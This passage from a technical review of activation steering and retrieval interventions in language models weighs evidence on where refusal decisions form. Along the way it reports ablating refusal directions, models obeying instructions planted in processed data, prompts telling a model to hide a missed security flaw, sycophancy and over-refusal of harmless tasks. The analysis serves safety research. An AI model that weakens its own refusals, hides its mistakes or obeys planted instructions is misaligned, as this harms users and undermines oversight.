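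The geometry alone is modest evidence for that. Most pairs of directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and these two come from different token positions. Part of the growth in length may reflect larger states in later layers, since the states at layer 18 are unusually large.

The steering experiments are more informative. In the first, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm vector once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to follow the log-probability of a refusal token through the remaining layers.

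| Layer | Without steering | With steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

The effect is nearly intact at layer 12 but gone by the output, through either self-repair or fading. Injecting the vector at several layers extended the effect by only one or two layers.

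In the second experiment, the researchers added the same vector at layer 10 on every generation step, scaled to about 27% of the state's usual length. The model then refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of benign prompts (1% to 13%). With a random vector of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts, so most of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

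Kompella and Mahajan infer that the refusal takes shape over the course of generation and that no single pass can produce it. The success of repeated steering supports the first claim. The second is less certain because the two experiments measured different things. A log-probability of −38 is a chance of about 2 in 10¹⁷, so a refusal token was not a realistic candidate at that step with or without the vector, which is unsurprising in a model that writes its reasoning first. A single injection could still have changed the opening of that reasoning, and eventually the answer, without making a refusal token more likely at that step. Steering one step and then judging the finished answer would test this. The refusal margin that Foo and Lee used for audio models would not detect such an effect either, because it measures only the first token.

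### Where the harm vector stops working

Repeated steering worked much better in the first half of the network:

| Layer steered at every step | Answered harmful prompts turned into refusals |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

The 80% at layer 10 doesn't match the 65% from the main experiment, which used the same layer and strength, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The sweep may have been very small, since the first four percentages match 13, 14, 12 and 7 out of 15, and the last matches 4 out of 14. If there were only about 15 prompts per layer, the 95% confidence interval around 80% would run from roughly 55% to 93%, so chance could explain the mismatch. The ranking of layers 5, 8 and 10 would then mean little, though the drop after layer 10 would still be hard to dismiss.

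Kompella and Mahajan infer from that drop that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12. But they used the same steering strength at every layer, and stronger steering might still have worked at the later ones.

Layer 12 may be near the commitment point for the harm vector, but at least one other edit can change the decision after that layer. Halving the output of the attention module at layer 18, the last layer, turned 54% of the answered harmful prompts into refusals.

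### What each repair costs

The idea of weakening that attention module came from an analysis of what raises and lowers the refusal token's score. At layer 18, the expert block adds 9.5 to the score and the attention module subtracts 8.9, while the other layers contribute almost nothing. Kompella and Mahajan therefore tried each of two edits, strengthening the experts and weakening the attention. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The unedited model scores about 15.

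| Edit | Answered harmful prompts turned into refusals | Perplexity, relative to unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Halve attention output, layer 18 | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut it to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the expert block's output, layer 18 | 50% (6 prompts) | 2.16 |
| Triple the expert that all tokens share, layer 18 | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit eight attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Ablate four attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |
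| Add harm vector at layer 10, every step | 65% | not measured |

Among the repairs whose effect on benign prompts is known, halving the attention output works best, and it led the model to refuse only 1 of 35 such prompts. Cutting the output to a quarter restored fewer refusals than halving it did. The paper's description of this module as a brake on refusal is therefore too simple, because releasing a brake further should restore more refusals.

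The other rows should be read with some caution. Doubling the expert block produced more degraded text than clean refusals. Most outputs in the head experiments reached the length limit before the model committed to an answer, so those edits might have done better with a higher limit. The prompts also differed between rows, and the most effective repair has no figure for any damage it did to the model. Perplexity was measured on WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, so it could miss damage to the model's Hindi or Tamil, the languages the repair is meant to help.

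The gap between languages may come from expert routing in the later layers. Of the ten experts most strongly associated with harm in English, each Indian language shares five to seven at layer 11 but at most two at layer 18. This is only a correlation, and forcing Hindi prompts through the English experts would test the explanation more directly.

Some of these findings recur in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model that complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. A late expert block again pushes towards refusal, and an attention module pushes equally hard against it. Weakening the attention module left perplexity unchanged, but the paper doesn't report how many refusals this restored. Strengthening the experts raised the refusal rate by 24 points to 59%, but strengthening them further made the text incoherent. The version of Qwen3 tested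 doesn't write out its reasoning, so the evidence that refusal forms over many steps still comes only from Sarvam-30B.

### Commitment depth in Llama and OLMo

Models without written reasoning also differ in how late in a single run the decision to refuse can still be changed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared them using pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping the employer's records honestly. The experiment swapped internal states between the two requests at one layer, then measured how far the swap moved the model along its refusal direction at the last token before the reply.

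In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing harmful content with harmless content lowered the refusal reading by 0.12 at layer 8, 0.11 at layer 12 and 0.20 at layer 14. At layer 16, the change was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. In OLMo-3-7B, the same kind of swap at layer 16 lowered the reading by 0.62. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama commits before layer 16 and OLMo at or after it.

However, Llama's commitment holds in only one direction. Swapping in harmful content at layer 16 still raised the refusal reading by 0.142 (95% interval 0.086 to 0.212), so layer 16 may not be too late for an engineer who wants Llama to refuse more often.

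These numbers describe internal states, not answers, which matters most for OLMo. It refused only about 17% of the most serious requests in one of the study's graded test sets, leaving few refusals to study. On a different set of 100 harmful requests, it refused 62%. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction at layer 16 throughout generation on this second set, which changed 50 of the 100 decisions, while five random directions changed none. The edit could therefore change OLMo's decisions, but it was nearly useless for controlling them. Seventeen refusals became answers and 33 answers became refusals, which raised the refusal rate to 78%. An engineer who checked only whether the layer had a strong effect would have missed that the effect went both ways.

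Qwen2.5-7B responded to swaps both ways at the layer where its refusal direction was measured. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning, and its decision could still change either way while it did so, though the evidence comes from only 17 requests.

### A late edit to the same Llama model

Steering much later than layer 16 can also reduce refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied the model's refusals of harmless tasks that involve alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of a violent sentence. They first patched single attention heads by copying a head's output at the final token from a prompt the model had answered into one it had refused. The three most effective heads, all in layers 29 and 30, each reversed 3 of 49 refusals. Steering layer 30 alone then cut the over-refusal rate from 55% to 17.55%.

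Maskey and colleagues infer that many late components produce the refusal together, so changing one of them has little effect. This may be right, but the two interventions differ in more than the number of components. Patching changed a head's output, which is a small part of what enters the residual stream, and only at a single token, while steering changed the whole stream. Patching the full state at layer 30 would show whether patching the heads failed because each head contributes so little or because patching is a weaker kind of edit than steering.

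The success at layer 30 is also consistent with the claim that Llama commits before layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson changed the evidence of harm the model was using, and by layer 16 removing that evidence no longer mattered. A vector added near the output can suppress the words of a refusal without changing that evidence. If that happened at layer 30, the vector would probably suppress correct refusals too, but Maskey and colleagues report no figures for harmful requests there.

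Their other results suggest that this danger is real. Removing one general refusal direction lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but also lowered correct refusals from 65% to 20%. Using a separate direction for each task eliminated over-refusal, but still cut correct refusals to 30%. The second method is more precise, as they claim, but a model that loses more than half of its correct refusals isn't ready for use. All these figures come from single runs.

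### Steering the first step

For some behaviours, one early edit is enough because the text the model then generates sustains the effect. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions directly, without explanation. For the first generated token only, they amplified sparse autoencoder features that are more active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Amplifying one feature raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it achieved when asked to reason.

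In one example from the same model, the most likely first tokens without steering were answers or parts of answers, such as "$" and "16". With steering, the most likely first token became "Let", a common way to begin a worked solution. Forcing the unsteered model to start with "Let" would show how much of the gain comes from that word alone.

The effect shrank as the edit moved to later steps. With a single feature, accuracy dropped sharply once the edit moved past the first step and soon approached the unsteered level. With ten features, it declined more gradually. He and colleagues suggest that starting to reason early leaves more room for the necessary calculations. That seems plausible, but this task makes the first step look more important than it is. Unsteered answers averaged only 17 tokens, and a model that has already written "16" has little left to reason about. The researchers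 also identified the features at the first step and tuned the steering strength for it, which put later steps at a disadvantage.

Steering at the right step doesn't help if the steering direction is poor. Adding an ordinary difference-of-means vector at the first step raised Llama's accuracy to 68.4% but barely changed Qwen3-4B's, which went from 34.5% to 34.6%. Amplifying selected features instead raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 60.0%.

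The first step probably matters less for refusal in a reasoning model, because the model may write hundreds of tokens before it refuses or complies, and its decision can change at any of them. The successful intervention in Sarvam-30B acted on all of these tokens.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

Steering every token can damage the text, so Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, set a budget for the share of tokens they could steer and asked where to spend it. Their simpler method steers the tokens whose states point least towards the target behaviour. The other also keeps a record of recent tokens. If eₜ is how far token t falls short of the target, the method updates a running average of the shortfall and steers with probability pₜ:

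ēₜ = (1 − β) ēₜ₋₁ + β eₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κₚ eₜ + κᵢ ēₜ, kept between 0 and 1

With made-up values of β = 0.2, p₀ = 0.2, κₚ = 0.1 and κᵢ = 0.3, a single token that falls short by 1 after a run of good ones gives ē = 0.2 and a 36% chance of steering. If every recent token has fallen short by 1, ē approaches 1 and the chance rises toward 60%. The method therefore steers more often during sustained drift than after an isolated lapse.

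With equal numbers of steered tokens, these two methods changed behaviour more than the alternatives, especially when few tokens were steered. Eshraghi and colleagues held the vector and strength constant, so this is good evidence that the choice of moment itself matters. But the shortfall is measured along the steering vector, so a text could score as on target when a reader would disagree. The gap between such a measurement and the actual output can be wide, as in the speech encoders where a probe registered a large shift but the transcripts barely improved.

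### What the written reasoning carries

During a long stretch of reasoning, a model's internal state can reveal more about the next few words than about the eventual answer. Han and colleagues tested this on the same multi-candidate puzzles where swapping states usually changed the next candidate named but almost never the final answer. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while a second probe at the same position identified the eventual answer only 22% of the time, barely above chance. The eventual answer became readable shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Probe accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens earlier, 39% four tokens earlier and 86% one token earlier.

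On these puzzles, steering against a candidate that shows up clearly in the internal state would mostly change which candidate the model discussed next, because the model could still use the puzzle and its earlier reasoning when generating later tokens. An engineer who saw that candidate might mistake it for the model's final choice and steer against it.

The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions. A probe predicted the final answer with 73% accuracy before the model had mentioned it. The model, task and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change caused the reversal. Neither result establishes a point at which reasoning models generally decide.

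Written reasoning can also partly resist an internal edit, as Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found in one model.

### Predicting the outcome before the model reaches it

A more direct way to find when the decision is made is to stop the model after each sentence, have it complete the response many times from that point, and count the outcomes. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) did this with four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. They first generated ten complete responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced different outcomes across the ten responses, so for those prompts the outcome could not have been settled before the model began to write.

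Kortukov and colleagues then generated ten continuations from the end of every sentence in each response. In one example, seven of the ten continuations complied when the response began "Okay, so I need to", and four of ten complied when it began "Alright, so I need to". They cite this as a case of trivial wording changing the outcome, but with only ten continuations each, the difference could easily be chance.

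Generating so many continuations is too slow for everyday use, so probes were trained to predict the result from the model's internal state at the end of each sentence. In 64% to 91% of cases, the probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Probes trained only on final answers were much less accurate during the reasoning but matched the others at the end. Recognising a refusal in finished text and predicting one from unfinished reasoning evidently depend on different information.

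This may affect where a steering vector should come from. Engineers often build one by averaging the model's internal states over finished answers, but *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that vectors from answer text alone were weak. The best ones came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model started to write.

Kortukov and colleagues used their probes to choose between sentences, rather than turning the probes into vectors. The model writes several versions of its next sentence, and the method keeps the one for which the model's internal state most strongly predicts the wanted behaviour. This repeats until the response is complete. The table shows how often each model complied with unsafe requests, and how often it obeyed an instruction planted in the data it was processing, when the method steered it away from these behaviours.

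| Model | Complied, unsteered | Complied, steered | Obeyed planted instruction, unsteered | Obeyed planted instruction, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70.2% | 29.0% | 61.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.3% | 35.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.7% | 3.3% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 52.0% | 32.3% | 86.0% | 77.7% |

The method hardly reduced text quality, which makes sense because the model wrote every sentence without any internal edit. Ordinary activation steering was stronger for three of the six behaviours in gpt-oss-20b and for most of them in QwQ-32B. For refusal, planted instructions and one other behaviour, ordinary steering broke nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's responses.

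That comparison probably understates how well activation steering can work. In the sweep that Kortukov and colleagues describe, the weakest push was half the average length of the model's states and was applied to every generated token. The push that worked in Sarvam-30B was only 27% of the usual length. A finer search might have found a strength that changed gpt-oss-20b's behaviour without breaking the text.

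Unlike activation steering, sentence selection can only choose among candidates the model would generate anyway. If 10% of possible next sentences lead towards refusal, five candidates will include at least one of them 41% of the time. If 0.1% do, the figure is 0.5%. The method is therefore best suited to requests that the model might either answer or refuse. For a request that it would almost always answer, an engineer would need to change the internal state or the input.

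## Retrieval as the stage that decides

In a system with a retriever, an engineer can change the answer by changing what the search returns, without editing the language model.

### How a document can settle the answer

Retrieval usually takes three steps. First, an embedder, a small neural network separate from the language model, turns every document in a collection into a vector. Second, the embedder turns the question into a vector, and the system ranks the documents by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the question's. Third, the system pastes the text of the top document or documents into the prompt, and the language model (here called the reader) writes an answer.

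Suppose someone asks for a leader of a civil rights movement. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a page about Martin Luther King Jr. is at (1, 0) and a page about Rosa Parks is at (0, 1). The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the language model gets the page about King. If retraining the embedder moves the question to (0.6, 0.8), the model gets the page about Parks instead. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case like this. The same Llama 3.1 405B model answered "Martin Luther King Jr." with the original embedder and "Rosa Parks" with a retrained one.

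A smaller change, to (0.75, 0.66), would leave King's page on top. The reader would then receive the same text, so its answer could change only through random sampling. A null result from a slight edit to the embedder is therefore poor evidence that the retriever doesn't matter.

However, the top document doesn't always determine the answer. On a question about the government's role in renewable energy, a retrained embedder returned a Republican argument for free markets. Llama 8B chose the free-market answer, but Gemma 9B, given the same document, chose government investment.

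### From embedder bias to system bias

Kim and colleagues measured how much such changes matter on average. Their score is the share of items that favour one group minus the share that favour the other. It runs from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women) for gender, and from −1 (always liberal) to 1 (always conservative) for politics. They calculated it for the top documents (E), the model's answers without a document (L) and its answers with one (R).

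They retrained an embedder with 109 million parameters in 120 ways, half for gender and half for politics, so that it favoured women or conservative views to varying degrees. They then connected 20 embedders from each half to six language models, keeping the questions and the document collection the same. In every model, the system's bias rose roughly in a straight line with the embedder's:

R = sE + L + ε

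The sensitivity s is how much of a change in embedder bias reaches the answers, and ε is what the other terms don't account for. The paper plots the lines but doesn't give the sensitivities, so those in the last column below are estimated from two points: the original embedder (E = −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics) and the embedder bias at which the system became neutral.

| Model and topic | Model alone (L) | With original embedder (R) | Embedder bias for a neutral system | Estimated s |
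|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, gender | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Llama 405B, gender | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 27B, gender | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B, politics | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Llama 405B, politics | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, politics | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 27B, politics | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

The leftover term can be large. For Llama 8B on politics, sE + L is 0.60 × (−0.43) − 0.85 = −1.11, which is below the lowest possible score. The measured bias was −0.50, so ε is about 0.61. Some of that may come from the prompt, which told the model to answer from the context only when there was a document. It is safer to combine L and ε into one intercept c, measured with documents present. The system is then neutral when

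E = −c/s

For Llama 8B, c is −0.50 + 0.60 × 0.43 = −0.24, so the embedder needs a bias of 0.24/0.60 = 0.40. This is the measured value the estimate was built on. Using the model's own bias of −0.85 in place of c would give 0.85/0.60 = 1.42. Since an embedder's bias cannot exceed 1, an engineer would wrongly conclude that retrieval could not balance this system.

The intercept also explains why a neutral embedder may not produce a neutral system. When E is 0, R equals c, so Llama 8B would still lean liberal by 0.24. The embedder has to lean the other way to cancel this.

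This stops working when the sensitivity is close to zero. With the same intercept and s = 0.1, the embedder would need a bias of 2.4, and even one that returned only conservative documents would leave the system with a bias of −0.14. The embedder can cancel the bias only if s is at least as large as the absolute value of c. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen 2 7B did not meet this condition on politics. Gemma 27B also had a low sensitivity, but almost no political bias to cancel.

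Retraining the embedder did little damage to general retrieval quality. On a standard measure of the top document's relevance, the original embedder scored 0.526. The retrained embedders that balanced each system scored 0.519 to 0.528 for gender and 0.481 to 0.526 for politics.

A neutral average can still hide a lot. A system that named a man for every question about science and a woman for every question about dance could score zero. The political scores for documents are also rough, because they come from a language model that agreed with human annotators 60% of the time. (The annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time.)

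The collection is another place to intervene. When Kim and colleagues varied the balance of a small collection, the system's bias again changed linearly with that balance, both with the original embedder and with the one that had made the system neutral. The linear relationship broke down with a heavily retrained embedder.

### The rank of a document

Most systems give the reader several documents, and their order can matter. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the linear formula by giving each rank p its own weight:

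R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + c

In a made-up example, the weights for the first, second and third documents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the intercept is −0.1. A conservative document adds its weight and a liberal one subtracts it. With one conservative document above two liberal ones, the total is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. Moving the conservative document to third place changes the total to −0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.7, although the reader receives the same three documents.

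The researchers directly set the probability that each rank would hold a document from one group or the other, instead of retraining an embedder. They tried 36 combinations of probabilities with two documents, 64 with three and 243 with five, in four language models. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the combinations and used them to predict the results for the rest. For politics, the predictions explained 90% to 99% of the variance. For gender, they explained about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma with five.

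The most influential rank depended on the model and the topic. Llama relied most on the first documents for both topics. Qwen relied on the documents fairly evenly for politics but more on later ones for gender. Each document had less influence as the number of documents grew. With five documents, some of the weights for gender were negative, meaning that a document about a woman at those ranks made the system slightly more likely to choose a man. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting text may be responsible.

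They used the fitted weights to choose documents that should keep the bias within 0.1 of zero while losing as little relevance as possible. The measured bias met that target in 17 of 24 settings. For Llama with two documents, the gender bias went from −0.80 to 0.02. Gemma missed the target on politics in all three settings. The method had kept the most relevant documents in those settings, evidently because the fitted line underestimated the system's bias.

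Their baseline runs also include some evidence about refusal. Without documents, Gemma refused to choose an answer to 89% of the political questions and Mistral to 65.5%. With one document, the rates fell to 15.5% and zero. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as retrieval weakening the models' safeguards. But they instructed the models to answer based on the context, and if they used the same prompt without documents, the models may have refused because there was nothing to answer from. The models were also refusing to take sides, which may work differently from refusing dangerous requests.

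Refusals can make a system look fairer than it is, because each one counts as zero in the bias score. Gemma's gender bias score shrank from −0.673 with one document to −0.418 with five, while its refusal rate rose from 14.5% to 53.6%. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives −0.79 and −0.90, so the answers Gemma gave were more biased with five documents.

### Steering the reader when the text contradicts its memory

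If the reader model has the right document but doesn't use it, or relies on a false one, the remaining option is to steer the reader. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) gave three small models false statements, such as one placing Antarctica's Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas. Their steering vector is the model's mean state when the false answer appears in an irrelevant sentence, minus its mean state when the answer appears in a relevant claim. Adding the vector should make the model answer from memory instead of the text, and subtracting it should make the model copy the text.

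Steering restored the remembered answer only when applied to the tokens of the conflicting object, here "Americas". On one set of questions, the unsteered models almost never gave the true answer. Steering at the best layer raised the rate of true answers to 66% in Gemma2-2B, 74% in T5Gemma-2B and 25% in OLMo-2-1B. Steering at the subject ("Elkhorn Ridge") or at the last token of the prompt made Gemma copy less but did not restore the true answer. Farahani and colleagues conclude that the last token is too late because the model has already accepted the text.

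The paper's title claims that copying is easier to induce than recall, which is true only in some respects. Copying needed a tenth of the steering strength, did less damage to fluency and worked at all three positions. But it succeeded less often than recall, peaking at 34%, 46% and 15% in the three models. When the passage came before the question, the peaks were only 3%, 21% and 8%.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, did restore remembered answers by steering at the last token. Their steering vector is the mean state at that token for questions asked alone, minus the mean state for the same questions with a conflicting passage. Like REAL, their method picks a layer from recorded states instead of a steering sweep. It picks the layer where the two means differ most in direction. The table gives the results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with passages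 that contain a substitute answer.

| Model | Remembered answer: unsteered | Remembered answer: steered towards memory | Passage's answer: unsteered | Passage's answer: steered towards passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

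The two studies may not conflict. Lou and colleagues used larger models that already gave the remembered answer at least a third of the time, so many of their cases were probably easier to steer. They also used a different vector, which moves the last token towards its usual state when there is no passage. The last token has therefore been shown to be too late only for one vector in one small model, and nobody has tried both vectors on the same model and questions. Whether steering at the last token can work matters in practice because steering at the conflicting object requires knowing which words in a retrieved page are false, and an engineer who knew that could delete them.

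Even strong steering did not change some answers. Given a passage that placed the George V Coast in Africa, one model kept answering "Africa" at every strength shown. Steering also lowered accuracy when the passage did not conflict with the model's memory. On questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 81–98% with steering towards memory and to 86–92% with steering towards the passage.

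Lou and colleagues then used the same vectors on benchmarks with retrieved documents. On RGB, steering towards the retrieved text raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% and Gemma's from 71% to 88%. But RGB's passages are deliberately false, and the model scores a point for repeating the false answer. These gains are good evidence that the vector can make a model follow the text, but they give little reason to use it on pages from the open web. On CRAG, which uses realistic search results, the gains were only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

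In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a few sparse autoencoder features that control the choice. They strengthened one candidate feature at a time, recorded which others became more active, and selected as key features those that many others activated. They steered these features at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where they work best and in the layers before it.

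When a model had ignored the passage, steering made it give the passage's answer in 51% to 79% of cases on NQ-Swap and 59% to 76% on a second dataset, depending on the model. In Gemma, steering eight features together worked better than steering any one of them alone. When a model was already following the passage, it continued to do so at least 95% of the time.

The headline 18% improvement over an older method is relative, and more than half of it comes from Gemma on the second dataset, where the older method had chosen poor layers. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the model should follow the retrieved text, so their success rates include no cases where it should reject a false or malicious page.

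The weakest results come from *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025), which tested three Llama models on factual questions and on programming tasks whose prompts might include a notice that a Python function no longer exists. The researchers steered at the layer with the most accurate probe and along that probe's direction, two shortcuts that also did badly in the emotion and sentiment experiments. Overall success ranged from zero to 23%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, steering changed the source of only 2% of answers about capital cities.

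### Retriever, documents or reader

Changing the retriever makes sense when the reader's output closely follows the retrieved passages and the collection contains better passages to retrieve. Llama 8B on gender is a good example, with a sensitivity close to 1. Changing the retriever also preserves the reader's other abilities, because it doesn't alter the reader's weights or internal states.

If the collection lacks a good document, no ranking can return one. When every page about a drug gives the wrong dose, someone has to correct or replace the pages. An unbalanced collection also means that reranking for balance reduces relevance more. Zhao and colleagues had fewer relevant documents about women to choose from, and balancing the answers on gender generally reduced relevance more than balancing them on politics did.

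The reader model needs changing when opposite documents produce the same answer, as they mostly would for Qwen 2 7B on politics. Steering is less suitable when the model should rely on some pages and reject others, because a fixed vector favours the same source on every question. Filtering the pages, or steering only when a check finds a reason to distrust them, would work better there.

For safety, this advice is mostly an extrapolation. None of the studies covered here compares changing the retriever, the documents and the reader on the same safety task. Kim and colleagues varied the embedder and the collection but never steered the reader. Farahani and colleagues steered the reader but wrote the passages themselves instead of using a retriever. Zhou froze retrieval in one run of the earthquake study but did not test it as a separate place to intervene. If the speech assistant finds a page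 about password theft and then explains how to break into the neighbour's email, removing the page might make it refuse, or it might give the same instructions from what it learned in training.

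## Testing a site before relying on it

An engineer can see the effect of removing the page about password theft by removing it and reading the reply. One reply is not enough to rely on the edit for safety, because the edit also has to work on other requests, in other voices and throughout long replies, without making answers to ordinary questions worse.

### When a simple layer sweep is enough

The most direct method is to steer each layer in turn, judge the complete replies, and keep the layer that gives the best results. This requires no probes, patching or theory of which part of the model determines its behaviour. An engineer who only wants more refusals doesn't need such a theory, and this sweep measures the behaviour itself instead of a proxy that may not correlate with it.

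Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, ran such a sweep on an 80-layer Llama model. Their system prompts told the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, or to be dismissive towards people in distress. They steered it back towards honesty or compassion, and a second language model scored each reply from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. They chose the layer and strength with the best trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a well-prompted, unsteered model. Honesty steering worked best around layer 26 and compassion steering around layer 29. Two measurements that didn't use the second model's scores supported these choices: how similar the replies were to those of the well-prompted model, and how much probability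 that model assigned to them.

A layer sweep is enough when the system calls one model once, the edit has been shown to take effect, the judge scores complete replies to both harmful and harmless requests, and the best layer passes again on new prompts like those the system will receive in use. It isn't enough when a retrieved page or a second model call can change the answer, because a sweep of the language model can't show whether withholding a page works better. It also isn't enough when a rare failure would be serious, or when the engineer wants to claim that the model's decision happens at the best layer.

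### The test sequence

For a system with several stages, the following order puts cheap checks before expensive ones.

1. Define the decision by complete replies. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives the instructions is a failure, although the refusal margin would count it as a success. Writing the definition down first also prevents the engineer from adjusting it to suit the results.

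2. List every pathway from the request to the reply, and log whether the edit reaches each one. Without such a log, Prasad and colleagues would have mistaken an edit that never reached the written reasoning for evidence that the reasoning was robust.

3. Freeze or replace whole stages. Replaying stored pages or a stored transcript requires no steering vector, so a poor choice of vector can't spoil the result. For written reasoning, Boman suggests comparing the model's own text with a correct version, a slightly corrupted version and irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text shows whether extra tokens alone make a difference. Boman also suggests keeping the token scores fixed while changing how the system picks a token from them, which separates the model's preferences from the luck of sampling.

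4. Sweep sites within the stage that matters, varying layer, token position and strength together. Layer predictors such as d′ can shorten the list. The sweep should include groups of layers as well as single ones. In the driving model that Prasad and colleagues studied, editing the first 8 layers moved the path by 2.0 cm and editing all 36 moved it by 67.6 cm, more than any smaller block of neighbouring layers did.

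5. Repeat the best edits with control vectors. Bourrel and colleagues recommend random vectors of equal length, vectors computed after shuffling the labels, the opposite vector, and vectors that separate two halves of the same group. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as formal language, is another useful control because it resembles a natural direction more closely than random numbers do. If the steering vector and its opposite both increase refusals, the edit is probably just disrupting the model.

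6. Follow the effect through full generation and later turns of the conversation, since an early refusal can turn into compliance and small disturbances can build up.

7. Test on new kinds of input, such as other languages, noisy recordings and topics missing from the data behind the vector.

8. Measure side effects on ordinary requests, including many that have nothing to do with safety.

At every step, the size of an effect matters as well as its statistical significance. The weakest edit to the driving model moved the path by less than a centimetre, yet it separated perfectly from the control because the control didn't move the path at all.

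### An invented example

Suppose engineers want a speech assistant to refuse harmful requests more often. The assistant has an encoder, an adapter, a 28-layer language model and web search. The figures in this example are made up. The engineers record 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones on the same subjects. A reply to a harmful request fails if it contains usable instructions anywhere. They compute a separate refusal vector at each site and repeat each steering run with a random vector of the same length.

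| Change | Harmful answers (of 200) | Harmful answers with random vector | Harmless requests refused (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | n/a | 6 |
| Typed transcript replaces recording | 57 | n/a | 6 |
| No retrieved pages | 36 | n/a | 7 |
| Safety prompt | 30 | n/a | 12 |
| Adapter steered | 59 | 60 | 6 |
| Layer 12, prompt tokens only | 43 | 59 | 8 |
| Layer 12, every token | 12 | 56 | 14 |
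| Layer 12, every token, original pages replayed | 15 | 57 | 14 |
| Layer 22, every token | 54 | 58 | 7 |
| Layer 27, every token | 20 | 31 | 58 |

Replacing the recording with a typed transcript barely helps, so the speech stages probably aren't losing the words that make a request harmful. Withholding the retrieved pages prevents 24 of the 60 failures. The other 36 still happen, so changing the retriever can't be the whole solution.

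Steering the adapter does almost nothing. The engineers confirm from the logs that the edit changed every audio vector, and doubling its strength still leaves 58 failures. They then replace the adapter's whole output with the output from a harmless recording, and the assistant answers the harmless question. This shows that changes at the adapter reach the language model, but it doesn't locate the decision, because the swap would work whatever the model does later. The engineers can therefore stop trying this vector at the adapter, though they can't conclude that the adapter carries no information about harm. Text from retrieved pages bypasses the adapter, so no edit there can alter it.

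The probe is misleading. It is most accurate at layer 22, where it classifies 98% of requests correctly. After steering at that layer, a probe at layer 23 classifies 199 of the 200 requests as harmful, but the assistant still gives 54 harmful answers, only four fewer than with a random vector. Engineers who used probes both to choose the layer and to monitor the edit would have reported almost complete success. Probes were misleading in this way in a real model, the Wav2Vec2 speech encoder.

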